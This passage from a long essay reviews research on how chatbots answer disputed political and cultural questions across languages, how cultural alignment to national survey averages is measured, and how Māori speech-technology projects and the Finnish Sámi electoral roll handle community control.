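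A chatbot can also refuse to answer. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The models refused 3.3% of the time overall, but the two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused far more often in Russian than in most other languages. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT returned a link to a search page and a note that many websites had information on the subject. Both Russian models repeated fixed texts of this kind, so somebody at each company probably wrote them. But if the Aegean answers simply follow what Greeks and Turks have written online, there may be nobody to hold responsible for them.

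Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese, although their developers don't offer them in mainland China. These refusals aren't necessarily censorship, because Noels and colleagues also counted as refusals some answers in which a model said it didn't know the person. DeepSeek, Qwen and the French model Mistral refused most often in Arabic, which suggests that models can answer less well in a language even when nobody has a political reason to restrict those answers.

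### Why one study found little difference

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 109 historical events on which two of four countries (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) disagreed. They asked four models whose view was correct, in English, Russian, French and Simplified Chinese. Language made only a marginal difference to the answers, and a model seldom changed its position from one language to another.

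The most likely reason is that the researchers put both sides' views in the prompt. For the Greek Civil War, the model read an American paragraph about defending democracy and a Soviet one about foreign interference, then chose one or said that both were right or both wrong. A model judging two short texts can rely less on what it learned about the war from Greek or Russian websites. Alali and colleagues included no such material in their translated questions, and most people don't either when they ask a chatbot about a war.

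The choice of languages may also have hidden an effect, because French is not the language of any of the four powers, and neither side speaks Chinese in a dispute between Britain and the United States. The shifts are larger in the 14 events that divided the United States and China. GPT-4o mini chose China's view of three events in English and six in Chinese. But two other models, Qwen and Llama 4 Maverick, chose the American view more often in Chinese than in English, so even these shifts don't consistently favour the side whose language the researchers used. With only 14 events, two or three changed answers move a percentage by 14 to 21 points.

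The two studies' findings can both be correct for what each measured. To test whether including both sides' accounts reduces the difference between languages, researchers would have to ask the same models about the same disputes in each side's language, with and without those accounts in the prompt. If the accounts do reduce the difference, a developer could easily apply this by having the model write out both sides' positions before answering.

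### Three ways to answer a disputed question

A developer can have its model give each side's account in that side's language, give everyone the same account, or give everyone both. Noels and colleagues ask whether models should reflect the ideological narratives of particular regions. They would rather have many companies offer models with different outlooks than have the state regulate the outlook of each. A user could then choose a Chinese or an American chatbot knowing roughly what she was getting, whereas she makes no such choice when one chatbot changes its account according to the language she writes in.

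The argument for giving different accounts in different languages is that people have a right to their own understanding of their history, and an American company shouldn't correct Turks about the Aegean. Google Maps already does something similar by varying the name of the Gulf of Mexico by country. But a language rule would give the Turkish government's position to everyone who writes in Turkish, including a woman in Berlin who speaks Kurdish at home. If she asked about a Turkish air strike in both languages, she might get two different death tolls. OpenAI's rule against changing facts by locality would stop the company from doing this on purpose, but training data could still produce the difference unintentionally.

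Because she reads both languages, she can notice the discrepancy. Her colleague, who reads only Turkish, has no reason to suspect that there is another figure. Asking in both languages could even be useful, much as reading a Turkish and a Kurdish newspaper would be. But a newspaper has a name and a reputation, while the chatbot presents both figures in the same confident tone. She may reasonably stop trusting either figure, or keep the one she prefers.

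With a single account, she gets the same answer in both languages, and anyone who reads both can check that the developer has kept to it. This is the right approach for a death toll, where the chatbot should give everyone the same figure or range and say who counted. It works less well for a question of status, because whoever writes the account decides the dispute for all its readers. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max were perfectly consistent across languages on Ko's benchmark, but they had no passes in either one. At an American company, a single account would probably start from English sources, and a Greek or Turkish reader might never see her own country's best arguments.

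If everyone gets both accounts, someone who reads only Turkish can find out what Greeks believe and why, and a bilingual reader no longer has to ask twice. But two accounts can give a false impression that the evidence is evenly divided. When Alali and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Xinjiang, it called the allegations of abuse unfounded. A chatbot should report that Beijing says this, but it shouldn't give the denial the same weight as the documents and testimony against it. Two accounts may also be too few. If they are the positions of two governments, the chatbot again treats each state as speaking for everyone in it, but some Kashmiris want to join neither India nor Pakistan, and the Uyghurs have no government to put their case.

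Even the idea that Beijing and Taipei may each keep their own account of Taiwan is in dispute. Representatives of the two sides held talks in 1992, and Taiwan's governing party at the time later described the outcome as "one China, respective interpretations". Ko recounts that a Taiwanese official coined the name "1992 Consensus" only in 2000, and that the government that took office in 2016 accepted that the talks had happened but not that they had produced a consensus. A company that gave Beijing's account in Simplified Chinese and Taipei's in Traditional Chinese couldn't claim that the two sides had agreed to this arrangement.

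A better answer would say, in either script, that Taiwan governs itself under leaders its citizens elect, that Beijing claims the island but has never ruled it, and that few states formally recognise Taiwan's government. It would then explain that whether this makes Taiwan a country depends partly on what the word means, and say who holds which view. Beijing would object, and a company that operates in mainland China could hardly publish such an answer there, but an American company serving people elsewhere has no such excuse. The woman from Fuzhou would then get the same answer as her husband when she asked in the script she learned at school.

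## Culture measured as a national average

Researchers who want a model to reflect a culture usually rely on opinion surveys. They ask the model questions that interviewers have already put to thousands of people in a country, measure how far its answers are from the respondents' answers, and then try to close the gap. They call the target a culture, but it is nearly always the population of a state. Studies that don't use surveys also tend to define cultures by country. For example, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, sorted 57 Reddit forums into seven countries and used each country as a proxy for a culture.

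### The World Values Survey and its map

The usual source is the World Values Survey, which social scientists have carried out in waves since 1981. Interviewers usually question at least a thousand adults in each country, on topics including religion, family, work, migration and democracy. One question asks whether abortion can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The seventh wave targeted 57 countries, according to *Self-Alignment* (2024), and researchers often add data from the similar European Values Study. The survey is designed to represent everyone who lives in a country, whatever their citizenship.

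A researcher who wants a model to suit Jordan first tells it to answer the survey's questions with only a number, then compares its answers with those of the Jordanian respondents. One way to compare them is to plot the model and the country on a map. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of the questions, on subjects such as God, abortion, national pride and trust in other people, into two scores for each person. The horizontal score runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance. The vertical score runs from traditional values to secular ones. A country's average scores give its position on the map. The same calculation turns the model's ten answers into a point, and the researcher can measure how far that point is from Jordan's.

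*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the map's two scores account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers to those ten questions. Averages also hide disagreement. If half of a country answers 1 to the abortion question and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5, the same as in a country split evenly between 5 and 6.

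To tell these two countries apart, a researcher has to compare distributions, meaning the share of people who gave each answer. A common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Here each answer would have to move four points, although the averages are identical.

If the model's answers are far from Jordan's, the researcher can try *cultural prompting*, telling the model to answer as a person from Jordan would. She can also put real survey answers into the prompt as examples, as *Self-Alignment* did after matching each language to one country. Or she can fine-tune the model on survey data, which costs more but avoids having to name a country in every conversation.

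### Cultural prompting

Tao and colleagues made cultural prompting well known. In a study they later extended to GPT-4o, they asked five OpenAI models the map's ten questions without naming a country. The answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

They then told the models to answer as an average human being born and living in a particular country, for each of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers moved closer for 71% of the places. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. But the distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94, and the distance from Finland rose to 2.43, so Finnish users would have got a better match from a model that wasn't told their country. GPT-4o may have exaggerated traits it associates with Finns, but the study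 doesn't establish the cause.

OpenAI has since replaced these models, but the average improvement also appears in other companies' systems. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models that anyone can download. Telling a model that it was a citizen of the country reduced the average distance for all five, for example from 2.22 to 0.97 for Llama 3.3 and from 3.15 to 1.78 for the larger version of GPT-OSS. They then used software to search for better prompts, which they tested on countries left out of the search. The best of these searches beat the handwritten sentence for every model except Llama 3.3, but the distance remained large for some countries.

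Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, got much worse results. They asked five leading models to answer 180 questions as people from 15 countries would, and compared the answers question by question instead of condensing them into two scores. With a handwritten prompt, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With an optimised prompt, they were still almost twice as far, so the answers of people in another country would generally have been a better guide to a country's views than the models' answers.

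These findings conflict less than they seem to, because errors can cancel out on the map. A model that overstates how religious Jordanians are and understates their national pride could be placed at the right height, so the distance would look small even though both answers were wrong. Comparing answers question by question exposes these errors, so Khan and colleagues' test is the better guide to whether a model can speak as a Jordanian on a particular subject. They accept, though, that prompting may work in narrower cases than the ones they tried.

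A model's answers also depend heavily on how the researcher asks. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options, or asking for words instead of numbers, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested neutral, friendly and combative versions of the instructions on 12 models, two of which refused too many questions to appear on the map. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 map units, and one of the Qwen models by only 0.1. For comparison, cultural prompting had brought GPT-4o 0.85 units closer to the average country.

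Nguyen and Ahmad also compared each model's variation across repeated and reworded questions with the differences among models. In 42% of the cases they could calculate, the variation within one model was larger. This figure is probably too high, because they added two sources of variation in a way that overstates the total. It is also based on differences among models, which may be much smaller than those among countries. The models' general lean was still clear, since all ten that appeared on the map fell in its self-expression half, but a claim that a particular model is "closest to the Netherlands" is much less secure.

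Even a reliable prompt would have to specify whom the model should imitate, and these studies differ on that. The survey samples residents, Eren and colleagues' prompt describes a citizen, and Tao and colleagues' prompt describes someone who was born in a country and still lives there. The survey would count the Kurdish speaker in Berlin in Germany, while the citizen prompt would put her in Turkey. The prompt about birth and residence excludes her and all other migrants.

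### Whether better Danish brings Danish opinions

Most people don't tell a chatbot their nationality. A developer might hope they don't need to, because improving a model's Danish, for example, might also bring its opinions closer to those of Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this idea in *Multilingual != Multicultural* with English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o).

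They asked each model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic and to summarise the ten answers, rather than to give its own opinion. The prompts never named a country, so a Danish prompt pointed to Denmark only through its language. The 35 topics came from the survey and included abortion, army rule and whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. After discarding responses in the wrong language or format, they had 111 to 299 left for each model in each language.

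GPT-3.5 Turbo then sorted the imagined citizens into supporters and opponents. Rystrøm and colleagues compared the resulting level of support for each topic with the real level in the survey. They measured alignment as a correlation, which would be 1 if the model ranked the topics by popularity exactly as the real population did, and about 0 if there was no relation. They took each model's proficiency in a language from existing tests, such as questions on Danish idioms and the Brazilian bar exam.

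The table shows whether alignment rose with language ability, after adjusting for how consistent each model's answers were. The numbers in brackets are the estimated effects for the OpenAI models. The last column counts the models that matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where people speak the language. For English, those countries include Canada, Kenya and Singapore.

| Language | Effect of language ability, Gemma | Effect of language ability, OpenAI | Models closer to American opinion |
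|---|---|---|---|
| English | Positive | Positive (0.11) | 6 of 6 |
| Danish | Positive | No clear effect (0.009) | 3 of 6 |
| Dutch | Positive | Negative (−0.19) | 5 of 6 |
| Portuguese | Positive | No clear effect (0.089) | 0 of 6 |

The results for particular languages are fragile. The OpenAI estimates for English and Portuguese are almost the same size, but only the English one is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Each company contributed only three models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had nearly equal average scores on the Dutch tests, so the negative effect for Dutch depends mostly on how GPT-3.5 Turbo compared with the other two. The OpenAI results are still enough to support the main conclusion, which is only that better command of a language doesn't *reliably* bring a model closer to the opinions of that language's speakers.

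No model matched any population closely. The highest alignment was around 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the survey correlate at 0.7 to 0.95 on a slightly different measure. The models also gave contradictory answers when Rystrøm and colleagues reworded a question. Consistency predicted alignment better than language ability did, which makes sense because a model that keeps changing its answers can't match any country closely.

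Knowledge of a culture doesn't reliably improve with language ability either. *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Chinese customs, institutions and social norms. Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese model, got 87% of the questions right in Chinese and 78% in English, but the larger Qwen2.5-32B got 59% right in Chinese and 80% in English.

### How much people differ within a country

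Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that the national level may be too simple for measuring alignment. One way to test this is to ask how much of the difference among people's answers lies between countries, and how much lies among people in the same country. Statisticians measure spread by the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, which divides exactly into these two parts:

total variance = variance between countries + variance within countries

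Suppose people in two countries of equal size answer the question about abortion. The average answer is 4 in one country and 6 in the other, and the standard deviation is 2.5 in each. Each national average is one point from the combined average of 5, so the variance between countries is 1² = 1. The variance within countries is the standard deviation squared, 2.5² = 6.25, which makes the total 7.25. Country therefore explains 1/7.25 of the variance, or about 14%. The other 86% is variation among people who live in the same country.

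If we choose one person at random from each country, their answers will differ by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 (the square root of 6.25 + 6.25). If answers are normally distributed, the person from the less permissive country will give the more permissive answer about 29% of the time. This figure is rough because answers on a ten-point scale aren't exactly normal.

Knowing a user's country would help a chatbot only a little in guessing her opinion. If it always guessed 5, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be 2.7 points. If it guessed her country's average, the error would be 2.5. If it drew each answer at random from her country's distribution, it would represent the country accurately over thousands of answers, but its typical error would rise to 3.5 points, more than if it had always guessed 5.

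Real estimates are close to the example. Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman pooled 558 studies for "Does Country Equate with Culture?" (2016) and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values was within countries. If country explained 20% of the variance in the example, the person from the less permissive country would still give the more permissive answer about 24% of the time. Taras, Steel and Kirkman also suggest that it may make more sense to talk about the cultures of professions, or of rich and poor, than of countries.

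In "Whence Differences in Value Priorities?" (2011), Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz used three large collections of survey data, including the World Values Survey, and found more agreement than disagreement among countries about which values matter most. Conformity was the main exception. The high correlations in Rystrøm and colleagues' data fit this finding, but they partly reflect topics on which nearly everyone agrees, such as bribery, and countries that agree on those topics can still differ widely on others, such as abortion.

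Some questions do separate countries sharply, especially those about religion and homosexuality. Inglehart and Welzel chose their ten questions to capture the main differences among the world's cultures, so their map probably places countries further apart than a map based on ten random questions would.

Correcting a model for one group can also shift the problem to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele (*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, 2026) divided the American, Polish and Chinese respondents by sex, age and education, and had three models answer as a member of each of the 63 resulting groups. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worse than any model matched American or Polish respondents. They then fine-tuned the models on the five groups the models represented worst. For the Polish model, Bielik, these were all groups of older Americans. The training reduced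 its error by 17% and improved its results for all five groups. But its five worst groups were now all groups of older Chinese people, a shift that the average error alone doesn't show.

### What national averages are good for

Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede defended the country as a unit in "Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?" (2012). They grouped 299 regions from 28 countries by their inhabitants' answers to the World Values Survey. Regions nearly always ended up with others from the same country and seldom with similar regions across a border, which would not have happened if national borders were unrelated to people's answers.

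Their result is compatible with large differences among individuals. In the example, a survey of 1,000 people in each country would estimate each average to within about 0.16 points, so a two-point gap would be unmistakable. Averaging over a region also cancels out most of the differences among its inhabitants. The regions can therefore separate clearly by country even though, when one person is chosen at random from each country, the more permissive of the two comes from the less permissive country 29% of the time.

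A national average is useful to someone who deals with a whole population. A health ministry planning a campaign about depression needs to know how most people regard therapy, and a model that described their attitudes accurately could help it write the leaflets. But a chatbot usually deals with one person, for whom the average may be a poor guide, so some researchers have started to test models against individual respondents instead of countries.

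The difference matters most when the answer is advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated a case of depression as more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend that a friend see a therapist. Telling a model to answer as someone from China could also change its judgement, though this seems to depend on the model. Even if people in China are less inclined to suggest therapy, that is no reason for a chatbot to withhold the suggestion from a woman in Chengdu who describes weeks of not sleeping or eating. The average attitude might help it word the suggestion tactfully, for instance if she is likely to fear what her family will think.

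### Why an accurate average has no authority

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and a model could reproduce Jordanian opinion exactly. A gay man in Amman asks it whether something is wrong with him. Most Jordanians in the survey say homosexuality is never justified, so a model that matched the national average would tend to say yes. Tao and colleagues used Jordan to show how much cultural prompting can help, but moving a model closer to Jordan's point on the map might make its answer to this man worse.

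Using survey answers as instructions for a chatbot treats respondents as having voted for it to repeat their opinions to their neighbours, when the interviewer only asked them what they thought. Many people who disapprove of homosexuality might still not want a chatbot to tell a frightened man that he is at fault.

A survey doesn't decide what the rules are, even when it asks about them. Polls in Ireland had suggested for several years that most people wanted to relax the country's near-total ban on abortion. The ban ended only after two-thirds of voters approved a constitutional change in May 2018 and parliament passed a law allowing abortion on request up to twelve weeks. An average on a ten-point scale could not have produced that limit. Politicians had to propose it, opponents could argue against it, and a later parliament can change it.

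Survey results can't be repealed in this way, and they can also be old. A country's point on Tao and colleagues' map may combine surveys from as far apart as 2005 and 2022. Voters can replace a parliament several times in seventeen years, but the average still includes the 2005 answers of people who have since changed their minds.

The variation within countries makes this argument stronger. People need a procedure for making common decisions because they disagree. Unlike an average, a vote gives the losing side reasons to accept the result, because they had a say and can try to win next time. Groupings that fit the data better than countries do may still lack such a procedure. If nurses around the world turned out to share more values than Jordanians do, nurses would be a better statistical unit, but they would still have no parliament and no claim to make rules for one another.

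Surveys still have some advantages over governments. The World Values Survey can include people without a vote, such as Estonia's stateless residents, and it can record opinions that an unelected ruler would prefer to ignore. In a country without free elections, a careful survey may be the best evidence of what people want. For example, the answers of a thousand residents would be a better source on Emirati values for OpenAI than a minister's account.

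People under a repressive government may not answer surveys candidly, and some questions may not be asked at all. Tao and colleagues had to leave Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan off their map because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there, possibly because local teams couldn't ask about subjects such as homosexuality. Even where people speak freely, having better evidence of what they want doesn't make a company their representative.

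A chatbot can use survey results without claiming anyone's authority if it presents them as survey results. If a user asks what Jordanians think about abortion, it should give the figures, the year and the spread of opinion so that the user can check them. It should not assume that a Jordanian who asks for help agrees with the majority. A company may use national data to choose a cautious default, such as a more formal tone, but it should describe the default as its own choice and let users change it.

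National averages are least informative about small minorities. A group that makes up 1% of the population would contribute about 12 people to a representative sample of 1,200. That is too few to estimate the group's opinions reliably, and the average would barely change if all 12 had answered differently. Some minorities, however, have institutions of their own that can speak for them.

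## Māori language technology and the Sámi electoral roll

Māori and the Sámi are two such minorities. Māori share New Zealand with a mostly European majority, and the Sámi live across the north of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. Neither location nor language would identify them reliably. Most Māori can't hold an everyday conversation in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and most Sámi in Finland live outside their legally defined homeland in the north. But Māori tribes have trustees and membership registers, and the Sámi elect their own parliaments in Norway, Sweden and Finland.

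### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, New Zealand, whose broadcast archive goes back to 1990. To build software that could transcribe te reo Māori, it needed recordings with matching text, but few existed. In 2018, Māori speakers around the country recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, according to *Power to the People* (2022), a study of projects that involve the public in building AI.

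Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the station's team increased the model's training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours, and that the share of words the model got wrong fell from 27% to 10%. The team measured the errors on sentences it had chosen itself, so these figures aren't directly comparable with results for other languages. Lee, in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a post for the chipmaker Nvidia, gives the model's accuracy as 92%. An article reposted by Telkom University (2026) gives the same figure, and 82% for bilingual speech.

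A lower error rate did not always make a version better. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so they say *hakarongo* for *whakarongo* (to listen), but they spell it the usual way. One new version made fewer errors overall but began to misspell such words, turning *whakamua* (forward) into the meaningless *haka mua*. The language specialists held it back for this reason. It had also begun to confuse two tense markers, but they would have tolerated that because the sentences were still grammatical. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had caused the misspellings, and fixed them with about 90 hours of regional speech and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between Māori and English.

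A developer who looked only at the error rate would have released that version. Te Hiku answers to the five tribes of the Far North, so it prioritized how their members speak. Te Hiku has a weaker claim to decide for Māori elsewhere, even though people from all over the country contributed recordings.

### The licence and the refusal to share

Te Hiku releases its tools under a *kaitiakitanga* licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The Spinoff reports that contributors keep ownership of their recordings and that the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Outside partners have to accept the licence too, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. *Power to the People* adds that Māori had to take steps to keep companies from getting the 2018 recordings, and that they insist on being the ones who carry out any project that uses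 the data.

An open licence gives a tribal radio station and a giant technology company the same rights, but only the company could easily turn the recordings into a product and sell it back to the people who made them. Many researchers regard open data as a public good, so refusing such a licence can look ungenerous. Without good recordings, mainstream assistants may also understand te reo less well, and companies can still train on whatever they find online. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to the station's critique of OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, as "another case study in Colonisation".

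It is also unclear who should control a recording when its contributor and her tribe disagree. Shedlock told The Spinoff that individual ownership of data is "a very Pākehā" (European New Zealander) idea, because information about a family or tribe belongs to many people. If a grandmother wanted to give a company recordings of her own stories and her tribe objected, individual ownership would favour her and collective ownership the tribe.

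This question came up in 2026 over a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, which a University of Waikato student had built from recordings of one woman. In February the voice was close to public release, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026). By May the student's supervisor, Te Taka Keegan, was instead discussing guardianship of the voice with the speaker's three tribes, according to the article reposted by Telkom University. Google had helped fund the project without attaching conditions. Te Hiku, meanwhile, leads Papa Reo, a seven-year project funded by the New Zealand government. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes it as a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can build their own language tools and keep control of their data.

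### Control over data and control over answers

Māori and other Indigenous peoples call this aim data sovereignty. According to *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026), it means that an Indigenous people's own laws should apply to its data, rather than those of the state where the data is stored. A people could achieve data sovereignty and still have no influence over what a general-purpose AI assistant tells its members.

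Suppose a girl asks an assistant aloud in te reo whether she may give a speech of welcome on a marae, a tribal meeting ground. In many tribes only men give these speeches, but some Ngāti Porou women do too. Te Hiku's software could transcribe her question, and the licence would govern that step. A general model would then answer, and its developer decides whether it describes one tribe's custom, compares several, or tells her that the rule is unfair.

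Te Rangihaeata Hare, who heads a Māori-language school in the territory of the Tūhoe tribe, fears that AI will teach his pupils views and stories from outside that territory (Te Ao Māori News, *Me rongo te reo o ngā kura Māori i ngā aratohu*, 2026). He argues that AI isn't Tūhoe, Ngāti Awa or Ngāti Porou, and that Tūhoe should teach Tūhoe. By his reasoning, a single Māori setting would not be enough, because it would still bring in other tribes' customs. New Zealand's education minister has promised to write guidelines on AI in schools with the government's Māori treaty partners, but these would cover how schools use an assistant, not necessarily how it answers.

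Control of Google Maps is divided in the same way. Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026) reports that Google worked with the Māori Language Commission, a state body, on a voice that pronounces Māori place names correctly. The commission is the first guardian of the word list, and a wider group is to take over later. Google still makes the voice, which has a generic New Zealand accent, and decides what else the map shows.

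A community that controls its data could have some bargaining power over how an AI assistant answers questions about it. A tribe with good recordings might share them with a company on condition that the tribe's experts decide how the assistant describes tribal customs. *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reports a new partnership that aims to put *tikanga*, or Māori custom, at the heart of AI. For a general assistant, the partners would have to decide whose tikanga to use and who could change it. The Sámi have argued for decades over the related question of who may vote for the body that represents them.

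### How the Sámi parliaments enrol voters

To join the Sámi electoral roll in Norway, Sweden or Finland, a person must declare that she considers herself Sámi and meet an objective test, usually that she or a close ancestor spoke a Sámi language at home or learned it first. A child of someone already on the roll can also qualify. The state is still partly involved. In Sweden, for example, the Sámi Parliament's electoral board draws up the roll and a county authority hears appeals, according to the Swedish Election Authority's *Elections to the Sami Parliament* (2026).

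The Sámi Parliament in Finland has 21 members. It decides matters of Sámi language and culture and distributes grants, but it depends on the national budget for funding. Finnish authorities must negotiate with it over measures of special importance to the Sámi, such as mining in the homeland, although it can't veto them.

Residence in the homeland doesn't determine who may vote. A Sámi woman in Helsinki can enrol on the same terms as her cousin in the northern village of Inari, and her cousin's Finnish neighbour can't enrol unless he meets the criteria too. Location still affects who holds the seats, because at least 13 of the 21 members must come from the homeland, which guarantees the homeland a majority.

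### The Finnish dispute

Finland's 1995 Sámi Parliament Act added a third way to qualify for the electoral roll. Besides qualifying through family language or a parent's right to vote, a person could now qualify by descending from someone listed in an old land, tax or population register as a mountain, forest or fishing Lapp. Faktalávvu's *A Small Guide to the Sámi Definition in Finland* (2018), which supports the Sámi Parliament's position, calls this a loophole that the state added against the parliament's will. "Lapp" in these registers could refer to a person's livelihood, so the listed ancestor might have been a Finnish settler.

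People whom the Sámi Parliament rejected could appeal to Finland's Supreme Administrative Court. On 30 September 2015 the court ruled on 182 appeals and added 93 people to the roll. In most cases it made an "overall consideration" that included how strongly the applicant felt they were Sámi, without requiring them to meet any of the objective criteria. It accepted one person but rejected their sibling, apparently because the two had described their identity differently.

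The court's approach had some international support. In 2009 the UN committee on racial discrimination had called Finland's definition of a Sámi "too restrictive". But in 2012, after the court had relied on this criticism, the committee objected that the court had given too little weight to the Sámi people's right to decide their own membership.

Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then president of the Sámi Parliament, took the dispute to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. She accepted that a court could review enrolment decisions, but only to correct arbitrary or discriminatory ones. In its *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2019), the committee held that Finland had violated her right to take part in public affairs, both on its own and read together with her rights as a member of a minority. It reasoned that the Sámi exercise these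 rights partly as a group, so diluting the group's vote can harm each member. It also found that the court had departed from the agreed interpretation of the law and so had not relied on reasonable and objective criteria.

The evidence of practical harm was weaker. Sanila-Aikio estimated that the added voters had decided at least two seats, though the ballots were secret. A concurring committee member mentioned a claim that self-identification could open the roll to 512,000 people whom the Sámi Parliament did not recognise. That looks like an extreme upper limit, but the 2019 roll had only 5,873 names, so a small fraction of those people could have outvoted everyone on it.

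The decision did not end the dispute. Eye on the Arctic's *Finnish Court annuls 2023 Sámi elections* reports that the court cancelled the 2023 election because 72 people had been left off the roll. One of those added to the roll was Kari Kyrö, according to The Barents Observer (2024). He sat in the Sámi Parliament from 2020 to 2023, was missing from the roll for the next election, and stood again in the repeat election of 2024.

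### What the reform changed

On 19 June 2025, Finland's national parliament voted 150–27 for new rules, which took effect that August. The Sámi Parliament had approved the proposal by 15 votes to 3 in 2022 (Sámi Parliament of Finland, *The Parliament of Finland has passed the amendment to the Sámi Parliament*). Applicants must still consider themselves Sámi, and must also meet one of the conditions in the table.

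| Ground for enrolment | 1995 act | Reformed act |
|---|---|---|
| Sámi as a first language | Applicant, parent or grandparent | Applicant, parent, grandparent or great-grandparent |
| Ancestor recorded as a Lapp | Sufficient | No longer accepted |
| Parent's place on the roll | A parent who was or could have been on it | A parent on the roll for an election held in 2027 or later |

The main objection is that a language test penalises families for having been assimilated. If a great-grandmother's parents stopped speaking Sámi to her because school and officials expected Finnish, her descendants may fail the test as a result of the policy whose damage the Sámi Parliament exists to repair. The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations across the region, makes the opposite complaint in its *Statement on the Reform of the Sámi Parliament Act*. It supports a language test but doubts that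 a great-grandparent's language shows any living connection to the culture. The compromise seems reasonable for a body that deals mainly with language and culture, though it will exclude some people whose families have always regarded themselves as Sámi.

Applicants may also struggle to prove what language their ancestors spoke, because the usual evidence, a 1962 census of Sámi speakers, is incomplete. *Betänkande GrUB 4/2025 rd* (2025), a report on the reform by the Finnish Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, therefore requires officials to consider other evidence, such as church records, and to accept what is reasonably sufficient.

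The committee also strengthened the appeals process. Appeals go first to a new board, whose members are proposed by the Sámi Parliament and appointed by the government. Under the original bill, members without legal training could have formed a majority of the panel, and the Supreme Administrative Court could have heard only a few kinds of further appeal. The committee changed both rules because enrolment matters greatly to the individual as well as to the Sámi people. A rejected applicant can still ask the court to hear her case on the ordinary grounds.

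Finland's national parliament therefore has the final say. It could have changed the criteria without Sámi consent, whereas it can't change the self-government act of Åland, an autonomous group of islands, unless Åland's own parliament agrees. The Sámi have a procedure for deciding together, but another body sets the procedure's limits and decided who could vote in the first election, as the boundary problem suggests some body must.

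### Self-government without a territory

The Sámi roll is an example of *non-territorial autonomy*, self-government by the enrolled members of a group wherever in the state they live. Two Austrian socialists, Karl Renner in "State and Nation" (1899) and Otto Bauer in *The Question of Nationalities and Social Democracy* (1907), developed the idea for the Habsburg Empire. Czechs, Germans and others lived in the same towns there, so any border between them would have created new minorities. Renner compared nations to churches, because Catholics and Protestants can live on the same street and belong to different congregations.

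Each adult would declare a nationality and join its register. The members of each register would elect a council to run their schools and cultural institutions and tax members to pay for them, while the common state kept control of defence and the economy. A Czech worker who moved to Vienna would still belong to the Czech nation and could send his children to its schools.

Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic, put Czech and German voters on separate rolls in 1905. Officials soon argued over whether individual children belonged in Czech or German schools, and sometimes overruled the parents. Estonia's German and Jewish minorities set up cultural councils under a 1925 law. A 1993 law revived the system, but it counts only citizens as members of a minority, so it doesn't help Estonia's stateless Russian speakers.

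Non-territorial autonomy works less well for people who depend on land. A Sámi herder needs pasture, and enrolling more voters doesn't stop a mine from being built there. An assistant's answers are easier to separate by person, since two neighbours can use different settings without affecting each other.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka offered a liberal argument for such rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). People can choose how to live only if they have meaningful options, and they mostly understand those options through a culture and its language. The majority gets this support without asking, because schools, courts and public broadcasters use its language. A minority may need special rights to have the same security. Jeremy Waldron had objected in a 1992 article that people build good lives from pieces of many cultures, so they need a range of options but not a secure place in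 one culture. This is true of many people in large cities, but it is less persuasive for a child whose grandparents' language has a few hundred speakers, because the option of living in that language may disappear.

Kymlicka also distinguishes national minorities such as the Sámi, who governed themselves before a larger state absorbed them, from immigrants. He thinks immigrants can generally claim fair terms of integration but not self-government. On his view, the Kurdish speaker in Berlin could ask Germany to accommodate her language, but Kurds there could not claim a parliament like the Sámi one.

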